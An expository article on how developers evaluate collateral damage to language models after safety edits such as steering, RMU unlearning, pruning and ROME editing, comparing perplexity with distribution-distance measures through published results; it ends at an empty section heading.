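# How to tell whether a language model still works after a safety edit

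## The four kinds of safety edit and what a check has to show

A safety edit is a change that developers make to a trained language model to try to make it safer. Some edits change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Others change only the activations, the numbers the model computes from each piece of text. There are four main kinds of safety edit. Steering adds a direction to the activations, or removes one, while the model runs. Unlearning is further training to remove chosen knowledge, such as how to make a virus more transmissible. Pruning sets chosen weights to zero, or removes whole neurons or layers. Model editing changes a few weights to alter the model's output about a single fact. The target of an edit is what the developers want to change, and everything else the model does is non-target.

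A language model uses the same weights for many purposes, so a safety edit can damage abilities it was not meant to change. This collateral damage may not be obvious. A model may still write fluent English after it has lost some of its ability to do arithmetic or begun to refuse harmless questions. To find such damage, developers compare the edited model with the original. They can choose from many measures, some of which need far fewer resources than others.

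### From text to probabilities

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes how a model works in five steps. First, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each its number in a fixed vocabulary; "cat" might become 1777. Second, the model looks up a vector for each number, a long list of values that training has fitted to the token's meaning and grammar, and adds information about the token's position. Third, the vectors pass through a series of layers, of which a small open model such as Llama 3.1 8B has 32. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward component processes the result. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so the vector for "bank" ends up different in a text about rivers than in one about loans.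 Fourth, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Fifth, a program picks a token using these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

The model outputs only these probabilities, so an edit to its weights or activations matters only to the extent that it changes them. Every check therefore either measures the probabilities directly or examines text generated by picking tokens one after another.

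### Steering

Steering acts on the residual stream. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used a common recipe, contrastive activation addition. It starts from a few hundred questions, each with two opposite answers, one of which shows the behaviour in question. The researcher runs the model on both answers, subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, and averages the differences. The result is a direction v. While the model runs, a program replaces each activation x at that layer by

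x′ = x + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength of the edit, and its sign determines whether the behaviour increases or decreases. One safety use is to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In Raj's experiments on four open models of 7 to 8 billion weights, subtracting the sycophancy direction lowered the average sycophancy of written answers from 2.29 to 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 4. A second language model, called a judge model, scored the answers.

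Steering does harm partly because the directions for different behaviours are seldom at right angles, so a push along one also pushes along others. Braun mentions models that refused fewer harmful requests when researchers steered them towards positive sentiment. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They graded three open models on 67 behaviours while steering one behaviour at a time, and kept α within the range where the text showed no sign of breaking down. Even so, steering one behaviour shifted roughly 22 to 33 of the others. The median shift among these was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, but far larger than the shift of about 0.007 from random directions. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or terser.

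A strong push can also make the text deteriorate, presumably because the later layers receive activations unlike those in training. Raj saw signs of this at strengths that had already passed a check on three benchmarks. In 12 of 288 comparisons, all from Llama 3.1, at least one answer had not ended after 4,096 tokens.

### Unlearning

The simplest form of unlearning runs training backwards. Ordinary training changes the weights so that the training text becomes more probable; gradient ascent changes them so that the text of a forget set becomes less probable. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write the quantity to minimise as

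L = E[log π(y | x)]

where x is a prompt from the forget set, y its continuation, π(y | x) the probability that the model gives to y, and E the average over the set. The trouble lies in the logarithm. As the probability approaches zero its logarithm falls without limit, so there is no point at which training has finished, and the updates go on changing weights that ordinary text needs too. The survey reports serious losses of general ability and great sensitivity to the training settings. Developers therefore often add a second term to the loss, which penalises changes on a retain set of harmless text. The ideal result would match a model retrained from scratch without the forget set.

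Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, gives the training a definite goal instead. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the method along with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Before training starts, a program draws a random vector u of length one and keeps it fixed. The loss then has two parts, both computed on the activations of one layer:

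forget loss = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t of hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over tokens t of harmless text

Here M(t) is the activation of the model in training, M₀(t) is that of the original model, and c is a constant that sets how large the scrambled activations become. Training minimises the forget loss plus a weighted retain loss, and changes only that layer and the two before it. The activations on hazardous text move towards one large, meaningless vector that the later layers cannot process, while those on harmless text stay where they were. The developers of RMU drew their hazardous text from biology papers and code repositories. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability.

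RMU is most likely to damage knowledge closely related to what it targets. Its developers first collected harmless texts on the same subjects as the hazardous ones, but these taught the model some of the unlearned knowledge again. The method worked better with a retain set of quite different content, so they chose Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The loss therefore limits changes to the model on encyclopaedia prose but does not specifically protect related harmless knowledge, such as the virology a medical student needs.

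### Pruning

For pruning, the developer has to know which weights serve the target. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, scored each weight W by

W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the model's loss on a harmful answer, a number that is low when the answer is probable. The score estimates, from a single pass over the data, how L would change if W were zero. The researchers listed the weights whose removal would make harmful answers less probable, struck out those that also matter for benign tasks, and set the rest to zero. A share of 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights was enough, which in a model of 8 billion comes to between 40,000 and 80,000. Compliance with harmful requests fell sharply, even under jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals), and most benchmark scores held.

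The limited damage was mainly to instruction following, and the pruned models refused more harmless questions about personal finance. Orgad and colleagues infer that some of the weights they removed normally limit refusal. Setting a weight to zero removes everything it did, so the damage depends on how much the target overlaps with other abilities and how carefully the developer selects the weights. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of removing weights from Mistral-7B. Removing 3% of them evenly, in one pass, lowered the model's score on a dialogue benchmark from 8.07 to 2.70 and reduced unsafe answers to harmful prompts only from 22.8% to 11.2%. Removing about the same share in small steps, and recomputing the weights' scores after each step, left the benchmark score at 7.13 and the rate of unsafe answers at 1.17%.

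### Model editing

The best-known editing method is Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats a weight matrix W in the feed-forward part of a middle layer as a store of facts. A vector k, the key, stands for a subject, and the product Wk returns a value v, which carries what the model has stored about that subject. Suppose a researcher wants the model to place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. She first finds the key, k\*, by averaging the activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over a number of short random texts. Next she searches for a value v\* that makes "Paris" the probable answer, with a penalty that keeps the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to what they were. Finally she sets

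Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

where C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and Λ is proportional to the gap between v\* and the old value. This is the smallest disturbance to the other stored pairs that still makes Ŵk\* equal v\*. The added matrix is the product of one column and one row, hence "rank one".

Most research on model editing concerns outdated facts. *CounterMoral* (2026) is closer to safety because it used ROME and other methods to change a model's moral judgements. For ROME, the key came from the phrase that describes an action. The main tests used GPT2-XL, a small, old model.

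A single edit tends to affect similar subjects too, since they have similar keys. When researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, two editing methods older than ROME also turned the physicist Robert Millikan into a medical scientist, but ROME did not. Many edits in a row do far more damage. According to *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), past edits enlarge the matrix, so later edits compute larger values, and writing these in enlarges the matrix again. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) reports that after successive edits with ROME and several related methods, programming models solved none of the test problems in most settings, and one model produced little but the syllable "def", repeated.

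Researchers explain the collapse in different ways. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) ties general abilities to the dominant directions of the weight matrices, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) look instead at directions along which the activations hardly vary. If an edit shifts the activations by c along a direction whose normal strength over n samples is σ, the relative change is √n·|c|/σ, so when σ is tiny, even a small shift causes a very large relative change. The two explanations are compatible because Ren, Song and colleagues don't claim that the weak directions carry anything important. For the same reason, theirs explains less well why abilities fail. It shows where the relative distortion is largest, but experiments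 have to establish the link to lost skills.

### Two meanings of "still working"

Saying that an edited model still works can mean either that it is as capable as the original or that it behaves like the original outside the edit's target. Suppose two developers each make a model unlearn dangerous virology, and a ten-question biology exam covers that topic in its last two questions.

| Model | Right on questions 1–8 (non-target) | Right on questions 9–10 (target) | Score | Non-target answers that changed |
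|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9, 10 | 7 | – |
| Edited model A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none | 5 | 0 |
| Edited model B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | none | 7 | 4 |

Model A is less capable than the original but behaves exactly like it outside the target. Model B is as capable as the original, but half of its non-target answers have changed. A developer who wanted to remove only virology would choose A, even though B has the higher total score.

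Real models show the same split. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compressed several open models and found that accuracy mostly stayed within 2% of the original, while the share of answers that changed between right and wrong was often above 5% and reached 13.6%. They separate capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, which measure how far a model has moved from the original. Si and colleagues found a starker split when they tested circuit breaking, a form of training that sends unsafe prompts to random outputs. The treated Mistral-7B scored 8.16 on the dialogue benchmark, slightly above the original's 8.07, but it refused every harmless prompt in a separate test, where the original had refused 22.7%. The benchmark score did not reveal that the model had become useless for a whole class of questions. Circuit breaking does not always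 have this effect. On the larger Mistral-Nemo, it changed hardly anything, including the harmful answers.

Evaluations of model editing often test for unchanged answers and general ability separately. Ren, Song and colleagues, for example, use "locality" to mean giving the same answers as before to unrelated questions, whether right or wrong, and test general ability with mathematics problems.

The distinction matters especially for pruning, because most of the evidence there comes from compression. Engineers who compress a model want it to use less compute but otherwise stay the same, so they count every changed answer as damage. A safety edit is meant to change some behavior, so a distance from the original model measured over all text mixes intended changes with unintended ones. Compression also commonly removes a sizeable part of a network, whereas Orgad and colleagues removed at most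 about one weight in a hundred thousand. Compression experiments are therefore a good guide to how measures relate to one another, but not to how much harm a given safety edit will do.

### Three tests of a measure

Measures of damage need testing too. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) tested measures of forgetting using a collection of more than 450 models. It notes that a metric that always returned the same value would be robust but useless for measuring unlearning. There are three tests for measures of collateral damage, and they differ considerably in difficulty.

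A measure passes the strength test if its score gets worse as developers raise the strength of an edit and abilities fail. Most measures pass, because almost everything worsens together. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two small Gemma models and found that, for methods with adjustable strength, combined side effects generally grew along with the effect on the target. The pattern was less consistent at low strengths, where some non-target scores improved. In Raj's experiments, the size of the push relative to the normal activations had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the rise in the model's loss on Wikipedia text. Any two quantities that rise with strength will correlate. Even the coefficient α would pass the test, although it contains no information about what the model can do.

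A check can miss the harm an edit does if it tests only facts too far from that edit. The ROME experiments tested models on randomly drawn facts after a single edit by each of seven methods. Accuracy stayed between 23.2% and 24.9%, compared with 24.2% for the original model. But on a different dataset, made up of questions about neighbours of the edited subject, plain fine-tuning cut the share of facts left intact from 78.1% to 40.4%.

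The ranking test is harder to pass. It requires a measure to put different methods in the right order when their effects on the target are comparable. The effects must be comparable because a weak edit does little damage, and setting two methods to the same strength doesn't make their effects equal. Si and colleagues tested two ways of pruning that each removed about 3% of the weights, with very different results for both safety and ability. Yang and colleagues found that the order of steering methods varied from one side-effect measure to the next, more so on the model with 2 billion weights than on the one with 9 billion. The choice of measure can therefore decide which method looks safest, and rankings that disagree cannot all match the true order of overall damage.

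The transfer test checks whether a measure predicts losses on tasks it does not contain. Developers need this most, because no set of tests covers everything users will ask. Raj chose steering strengths that, allowing for statistical error, lowered scores by no more than three percentage points on any of three multiple-choice benchmarks, covering academic knowledge, school science and everyday situations. The same settings lowered scores by an average of 10.24 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems not used to choose them. The test used only 64 problems, and the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 settings, so the average is more reliable than any single result. Still, the three benchmarks did little to predict the loss.

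### Gaming a measure

Gaming a measure means getting a good score, whether deliberately or through tuning, without preserving what the score is meant to measure. This can happen in two ways, neither of which requires bad faith.

One way for an edit to do well on a test is to include the test, or very similar material, in its training loss. RMU's retain loss holds activations steady on Wikitext, and researchers commonly use Wikitext to compute perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A good result there shows that training on the retain loss worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the model still handles legal contracts or Python code. In the ROME experiments, fitting the editing method MEND to the same kind of data as the test raised its score on rephrased statements of the new fact from 65.4 to 97.0, but lowered its score on neighbouring subjects, where nothing should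 have changed, from 37.9 to 5.5.

The other route is to tune against the measure by trying many strengths or layers and keeping whichever scores best. Some settings will look harmless on those particular questions only by chance. When Raj allowed a loss of one percentage point, 24 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had a usable strength on the questions used for selection. On fresh data, only 9 of the 24 still affected the target and kept the loss within the limit. Of the 15 that failed, 14 still affected the target but lost too much ability. Raj allows that cautious error margins may explain part of this, and with a limit of three points, 40 of 55 still met both requirements. Testing on fresh questions from the same benchmarks can expose settings that scored well by chance, but it cannot reveal a loss like the one on GSM8K, because the new questions leave out the same abilities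 as the old ones.

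## Screening the edited model with perplexity

The cheapest check needs no questions or answer keys, only ordinary text. A developer runs the edited model over passages that people wrote and records the probability it gives to each token, given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N, perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

The exponent is the average loss per token, in nats if the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is 1 if the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1, and 50 if it always splits its probability evenly between the correct token and 49 others. The test takes only one pass over the text because the model doesn't generate anything. The developer then runs the same test on the original model and compares the two perplexities.

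### Choosing the text

For the usual test on WikiText, *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a study of compressed models for finance, splits the test portion into non-overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens. The text, tokeniser and window length must be the same for the original and edited models, because perplexity depends heavily on all three. Published values for the unedited Llama-2-7B range from 2.67 on a set of instructions, in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on Task-Specific Performance* (Khanal and Capone, 2024), to 37.25 on separate English sentences, in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024). Separate sentences are hard to predict partly because the model has little context for their first words. An edited model's perplexity is therefore useful only when compared with the original model's on the same text.

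Measuring perplexity on one kind of text is rarely enough. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) pruned models made up of many parallel subnetworks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. He removed half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using a sample of mostly code to choose which to remove. Perplexity rose by 2.1% on code and by 131% on general chat. Jha accepted this trade-off because he was building a coding assistant, but a developer who tested a safety edit only on code would miss similar damage to other kinds of text.

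Formatting can distort the result too. Chat models expect a template, a set of fixed markers around each turn of the conversation. Including the template multiplied a Gemma model's perplexity by 14 over Jha's whole test set, and by up to 30 on single samples, so he scored the messages without it. When a model is steered, some programs add the steering vector only at tokens the model generates, and a perplexity test has none. Unless the program adds the vector at every position in the text, the developer will be measuring the original model.

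### When the edited model writes the text

Studies of steering often use "perplexity" for a different quantity. They generate text with the edited model, then compute another model's perplexity on that text. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used OLMo2-13B as the outside scorer because they could not know in advance how steering had changed the edited model's own probabilities. A broken model may well assign high probability to its own incoherent text.

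An outside scorer has its own weakness. Repetition is one of the most common kinds of damage from steering, and it can improve the score. Suppose a steered model writes a ten-token phrase and repeats it until it has produced 100 tokens. The scorer's loss is perhaps 4 nats on each of the first ten tokens, but only about 0.1 nats on each of the other 90 because the repeats are easy to predict. The average is 0.49 nats, for a perplexity of 1.6. Good prose at 2 nats per token would have a perplexity of 7.4, which looks far worse. Macocco and colleagues observe that perplexity can be low for trivially predictable text and high for fluent text in a complex style. They also found that steering strong enough to work made text less fluent, at least partly because the models repeated themselves.

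Perplexity on human-written text does not have this flaw, because the edited model doesn't choose the words. From here on, "perplexity" means the edited model's score on human-written text.

### What an average can hide

Perplexity can rise only slightly even when an edit makes some tokens far less likely. Suppose the original model has an average loss of 2.00 nats, and an edit raises the loss by 5 nats on 1% of the tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. The average rises by 0.01 × 5, to 2.05, and perplexity goes from 7.4 to 7.8. But an increase of 5 nats divides a token's probability by about 148, so a token that the model used to predict with a probability of 50% now gets 0.3%. If the affected tokens are the names, dates and doses in the text, the model may no longer be able to predict the words that contain the answers.

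A different edit might raise the loss on every token by 0.05 nats. Each token's probability would fall by about a twentieth, which hardly any user would notice, and perplexity would again be 7.8. A developer can tell the two cases apart from the losses on individual tokens, but not from the average. Small gains on other tokens could even cancel the damage in the average. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), which examines small models stored at very low numerical precision, makes this point about the definitions of rare words, and Dutta and colleagues argue that symmetric noise in the probabilities can leave perplexity unchanged.

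### The case for perplexity: collapse after one edit

The best evidence in favour of perplexity comes from model editing. Yang, Sun and colleagues wanted to know whether changing a single fact could ruin a model. They had to check tens of thousands of edited models in each of 24 combinations of model, method and dataset. Running benchmarks on all of them was impractical, so they computed perplexity on 50 sentences instead.

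The researchers used ROME to make single edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, starting from the original each time. Most of the edited models looked normal, but a few had enormous perplexities. They then gave the 30 models with the highest perplexity three standard tests, which covered physical common sense (PIQA), choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA). Scores fell steeply on all three. One of the edits that wrecked GPT-J inserted the claim that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter.

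In the full experiment, single ROME edits pushed perplexity above 1,000 in 77 cases for GPT-2-XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama-2-7B. In the worst case for Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 37 to 7,751. Accuracy fell from 78% to 51% on PIQA, where guessing gives 50%, and from 68% to almost zero on LAMBADA. For GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, most of the damaging edits had a single common word at the start of the prompt as their subject.

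Earlier evaluations had missed these failures, partly because they reported averages over many edits, which hid the few ruined models. The usual measures of side effects could also be misleading for individual models. One edited GPT-2-XL had a perplexity of 6,275 and scored close to chance on PIQA, yet it had a perfect score for locality (unchanged answers to unrelated questions). Another had the same perplexity as the original model and almost the same PIQA score, but a locality of zero. N-gram entropy, a measure of repeated phrases, also didn't reliably separate working models from broken ones.

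To test the measure more generally, Yang, Sun and colleagues produced versions of each of the three models at 23 levels of perplexity. They spread 20 of the levels as evenly as they could between the original value and 1,000, and placed the other three near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. They used any editing method that reached the right level. For instance, 18 successive rounds of fine-tuning brought Llama-2-7B to 97, and one ROME edit brought it to 9,613. On every task, performance tended to fall as perplexity rose, and all the rank correlations were statistically significant.

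Those twenty evenly spaced levels up to 1,000 are nearly 50 points apart, and Llama-2-7B starts at 37, so even the first step more than doubles its perplexity. The correlations therefore describe models that range from badly damaged to destroyed. They offer almost no information about an edit that raises perplexity by 5%, which is where most developers would like guidance. The researchers recommend using perplexity to detect drastic changes, not to make precise comparisons.

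Their results include a model that was badly damaged but had not collapsed. They applied 107 ordinary edits in a row to Llama-2-7B with MEMIT, a method related to ROME that spreads each change over several layers. Perplexity rose to about 100, a tenth of the threshold for collapse, and PIQA accuracy fell only from 78% to 71%. But on Natural Questions, whose factual questions come without answer choices, the share of correct answers fell from 18.6% to 1.2%.

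### The case against: losses at nearly flat perplexity

Work on compression shows that factual recall can fail even earlier. In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) built LLM-KICK, a collection of tests for compressed models, and applied it to Vicuna, a family of open chat models. They pruned the models with magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda also considers the size of the activations each weight usually receives. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes. Perplexity barely changed until they had removed about 45% to 60% of the weights.

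The researchers counted a pruned model as matching the original if it lost no more than 5% of the original's performance on a task. On FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, several methods met that standard with 20% to 25% of the weights removed, but none did at 30% to 35%, and scores then fell sharply. Other abilities survived more pruning. When given documents that contained the answer, the 7-billion-weight Vicuna still matched the original with about 40% of its weights removed, and the 13-billion-weight version with about 50%. Summaries of news stories also held up well.

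This pattern suggests that perplexity stayed flat because an average over running text mostly reflects the ability to use context, which pruning damages last. Running text supplies much of what a model needs to predict the next word, such as the topic, the grammar and the names already mentioned, while a trivia question supplies so little that the model has to rely on what its weights contain.

One might object that the perplexity text and the questions were simply about different things. Khanal and Capone removed that difficulty by computing both measures on the same 5,000 instructions and reference answers. They pruned half the weights of Llama-2-7B with each method:

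| Pruning method | Change in perplexity | Change in word overlap with the reference answer (F1) | Exact matches out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 121 |
| SparseGPT | +1.4% | −34% | 42 |
| Wanda | +6.5% | −44% | 19 |
| Magnitude | +151% | −64% | 30 |

Exact matches are a weak guide, because even the original model produced them only 2.4% of the time. Word overlap is a better guide. SparseGPT cut the word-overlap score by a third while raising perplexity by just over 1%. Perplexity still ranked the three methods in the same order as word overlap did.

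The two measures can diverge on the same text because a perplexity test always gives the model the correct preceding words, however badly it predicted them. When the model writes an answer, it has to continue from its own words, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of it. A model that has become slightly worse at predicting each word can therefore produce much worse answers.

The mismatch was even greater in Jha's results for code. One of his pruned models had a better perplexity on code than the original, but its success rate on programming problems was 58 percentage points lower. Perplexity could also rank pruned models in the wrong order. A version that kept a quarter of its experts had a lower perplexity on code than one that kept three eighths (5.45 against 5.89), but it solved fewer of the problems on a standard benchmark (79% against 86%).

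### Which rankings to trust

A developer choosing between several edits needs a measure that ranks them correctly. Ye and colleagues tested whether perplexity does this for six methods of compressing Llama-3.1-8B. Four of them quantise the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits, and two prune it. The researchers compared perplexity on WikiText with average scores on two groups of financial tasks. One group consists of classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence about a company is positive. The other consists mostly of questions that require calculations from reports and tables.

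| Method | Perplexity | Classification | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| RTN (simple rounding) | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

For classification, perplexity ranks the models in exactly the same order as their task scores. For numerical questions, only GPTQ is out of place. It has the second-best perplexity among the compressed models but scores nearly four points below AWQ and slightly below simple rounding. The rank correlation for the six methods is still 0.83. Perplexity identified the two pruned models, which were the most damaged, but misordered some of the models with milder damage.

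GPTQ's unusual position may be related to the text it was calibrated on. GPTQ uses a sample of text to decide how to round each weight, and in this comparison the sample came from WikiText, the same source as the perplexity test. Simple rounding uses no text, and AWQ uses it only to set scaling factors, so GPTQ had more opportunity to fit the kind of prose used in the test. Ye and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that fitting to general text protects language understanding better than it protects calculation, but they note that the comparison cannot prove it.

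A single number also cannot show which ability the model has lost. Pruning with Wanda preserved about 70% of the original model's classification score but only 35% of its score on numerical questions. Some of that loss came from answers that never ended. The original model reached the 2,048-token limit on fewer than 4% of questions, while the worst pruned model reached it on about 45%, usually because it was repeating itself. A perplexity test cannot reveal this fault because it doesn't require the model to complete an answer.

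### How large a rise matters

The evidence for and against perplexity seems to conflict partly because it concerns changes of very different sizes. The edits that destroyed models multiplied perplexity by a hundred or more, while the pruned models that had lost facts or skills often differed from the original by only a few percent. Perplexity detects general collapse reliably and with little compute, but it can miss a selective loss almost entirely. Safety edits often change far fewer weights than compression does, so selective loss is the more likely danger, and an unchanged perplexity is weak evidence that the edit did no damage.

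No fixed percentage rise in perplexity separates safe edits from harmful ones. *Saying, Not Knowing* reports that Qwen2.5-7B kept its knowledge of rare words at very low precision even though its perplexity rose by 45%, from 7.71 to 11.16. Khanal and Capone found serious losses after a rise of 1.4%. The tasks differ, so the results can't be used to rank the models.

Perplexity can rise without a loss of ability partly because it depends on confidence as well as correctness. If an edit makes a model more certain of every prediction, its preferred tokens stay the same, but each wrong prediction carries a larger penalty. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) derives this trade-off mathematically. A more confident model scores better than the old one only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. The paper also proves that if a transformer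 of the usual kind predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong at a very low perplexity. The proof does not establish how often users would come across such a sequence.

Developers who set a threshold should measure the rise in perplexity from the original model. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, had a language model choose which layers of another model to prune, a little at a time, and undid any step that raised perplexity by more than 15%. They compared each step with the one before, so small increases could add up. Pruning Qwen3-8B took 21 steps, two of which were undone. Perplexity rose by 34% overall on the samples that guided the process and nearly doubled on the full WikiText-2 test set, from 9.72 to 19.06. Accuracy on FreebaseQA fell from 50.6% to 25.2%, and for the smaller Qwen3-4B it fell from 32.4%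 to 2.1%. Simpler pruning patterns did even worse, so the rule may well have helped, but it did not prevent a large loss of factual knowledge.

Doubled perplexity on general text is still a bad sign. It accompanied large losses in capability in Llama-2-7B after the MEMIT edits, in Llama-3.1-8B after pruning with Wanda, and in Qwen3-8B here. A developer can reasonably reject an edit that causes such a rise without further tests. A rise of a few percent justifies only moving on to more demanding tests.

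### Gaming perplexity

The most direct way to game perplexity is to use it to design the edit. Some methods for pruning whole layers do this. They temporarily remove each layer in turn, measure perplexity on a sample of text, permanently delete the layer whose removal raises perplexity least, and repeat. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared this procedure with its own method, which deletes consecutive layers that barely change the direction of the activations passing through them. Both methods removed eight of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B and used text from SlimPajama, a broad training corpus.

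| Model | Perplexity on SlimPajama | Average of 15 benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.23 | 45.7 | 46.8 |
| Layers chosen by perplexity | 12.1 | 35.0 | 25.9 |
| Layers chosen by activations | 19.7 | 39.1 | 44.6 |

The model whose layers were chosen by perplexity had much better perplexity than the other model but did worse on average across the 15 benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, it was practically guessing, while the other model kept nearly all of its score. It did better on three benchmarks, including one on Chinese idioms by almost 13 points. Chen and colleagues were also testing their own method against a rival. Even so, the comparison shows that a perplexity score is weak evidence that a model still works once that score has guided the choice of edit.

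The perplexity method's choice of layers also depended on the corpus. When the researchers replaced SlimPajama with WikiText, one of the eight layers changed. With C4, a collection of web pages, three changed. The activation method chose the same eight layers with all three corpora.

Unlearning can cause the same problem by accident, because RMU's retain loss uses Wikitext. If that loss reaches zero, the activations at the chosen layer match the original model's on the retain text, so the later layers receive the same input and compute the same output as before. Perplexity on that text then stays the same, however much the model's handling of other text has changed.

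*The WMDP Benchmark* tests general ability with MMLU and a dialogue benchmark, so its results do not depend on perplexity. The overlap is more serious in a later paper, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which studies unlearning methods of this family. It takes its retain text from the test split of WikiText-2, which Kodathala and Vunnam, like many others, use to compute perplexity. Running the standard test on a model unlearned in this way would score it on its own training text. Using a different split would remove only the literal overlap, so a fairer test would use other kinds of text, such as forum posts or harmless passages from a biology textbook.

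## Measuring how far the edited model has moved from the original

A perplexity test can miss some changes because it uses only the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text. Comparing the probabilities that the edited and original models give to every token in the vocabulary can reveal these changes. The result is a distance, which is zero if the two models give identical probabilities everywhere and grows as they diverge. It shows whether the edited model still behaves like the original, but not which is better.

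### Comparing the models token by token

The developer collects prompts and has the original model answer each one, always taking its most probable token. She then runs both models over the same prompts and answers. At each position both models have read exactly the same tokens, so any difference in their probabilities comes from the edit. If p(v) is the probability that the original gives to token v at one position, and q(v) is the edited model's, two common distances are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and total variation:

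KL = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

TV = ½ · Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

Both sums run over the whole vocabulary, and the developer averages the results over all positions. KL, measured in nats, has no upper limit and becomes very large when the edited model gives almost no probability to a token that was likely under the original. Total variation lies between 0 and 1. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

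It is also possible to count decisions. A token flip is a position where the two models have different top tokens. An answer flip is a question that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, so counting answer flips requires an answer key. Here is a made-up position with only three possible tokens:

| | Original | Mild edit | Stronger edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
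| Probability of "Lyon" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "Nice" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total variation | – | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence | – | 0.023 | 0.090 |
| Token flip | – | no | yes |

The stronger edit moves twice as much probability as the mild one, but its KL is about four times as large.

Storing the original model's probabilities for every token takes a lot of space. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, calculate that a model with a 248,320-token vocabulary needs about 500 gigabytes for a million positions, but less than half a gigabyte when storing only the 60 most probable tokens. Also storing the total probability of the remaining tokens keeps the KL estimate accurate. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, stored the top 64 tokens and this total, and found that using the full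 vocabulary typically gave a KL only 0.3% higher.

Some token flips have nothing to do with the edit. Felicio found exact ties for first place at a median of about 1.2% of positions at the usual 16-bit precision, and a tiny disturbance can decide which tied token ranks first. Computing the last layer at 32 bits removes these ties. Two programs running the same unmodified model also produced different top tokens about 0.2% of the time, so a flip rate near that level is not evidence of damage.

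Fixed text makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out how differences build up when the edited model writes for itself. Once it chooses a different word, it continues from a text that the original might never have produced. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the KL divergence between two models' whole answers as the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over texts that the steered model has written. If 3% of top tokens flipped independently, a 100-token answer would stay unchanged only about one time in twenty. Flips tend to cluster, so more answers than that would stay unchanged, but fixed text cannot show how the others would continue.

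### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

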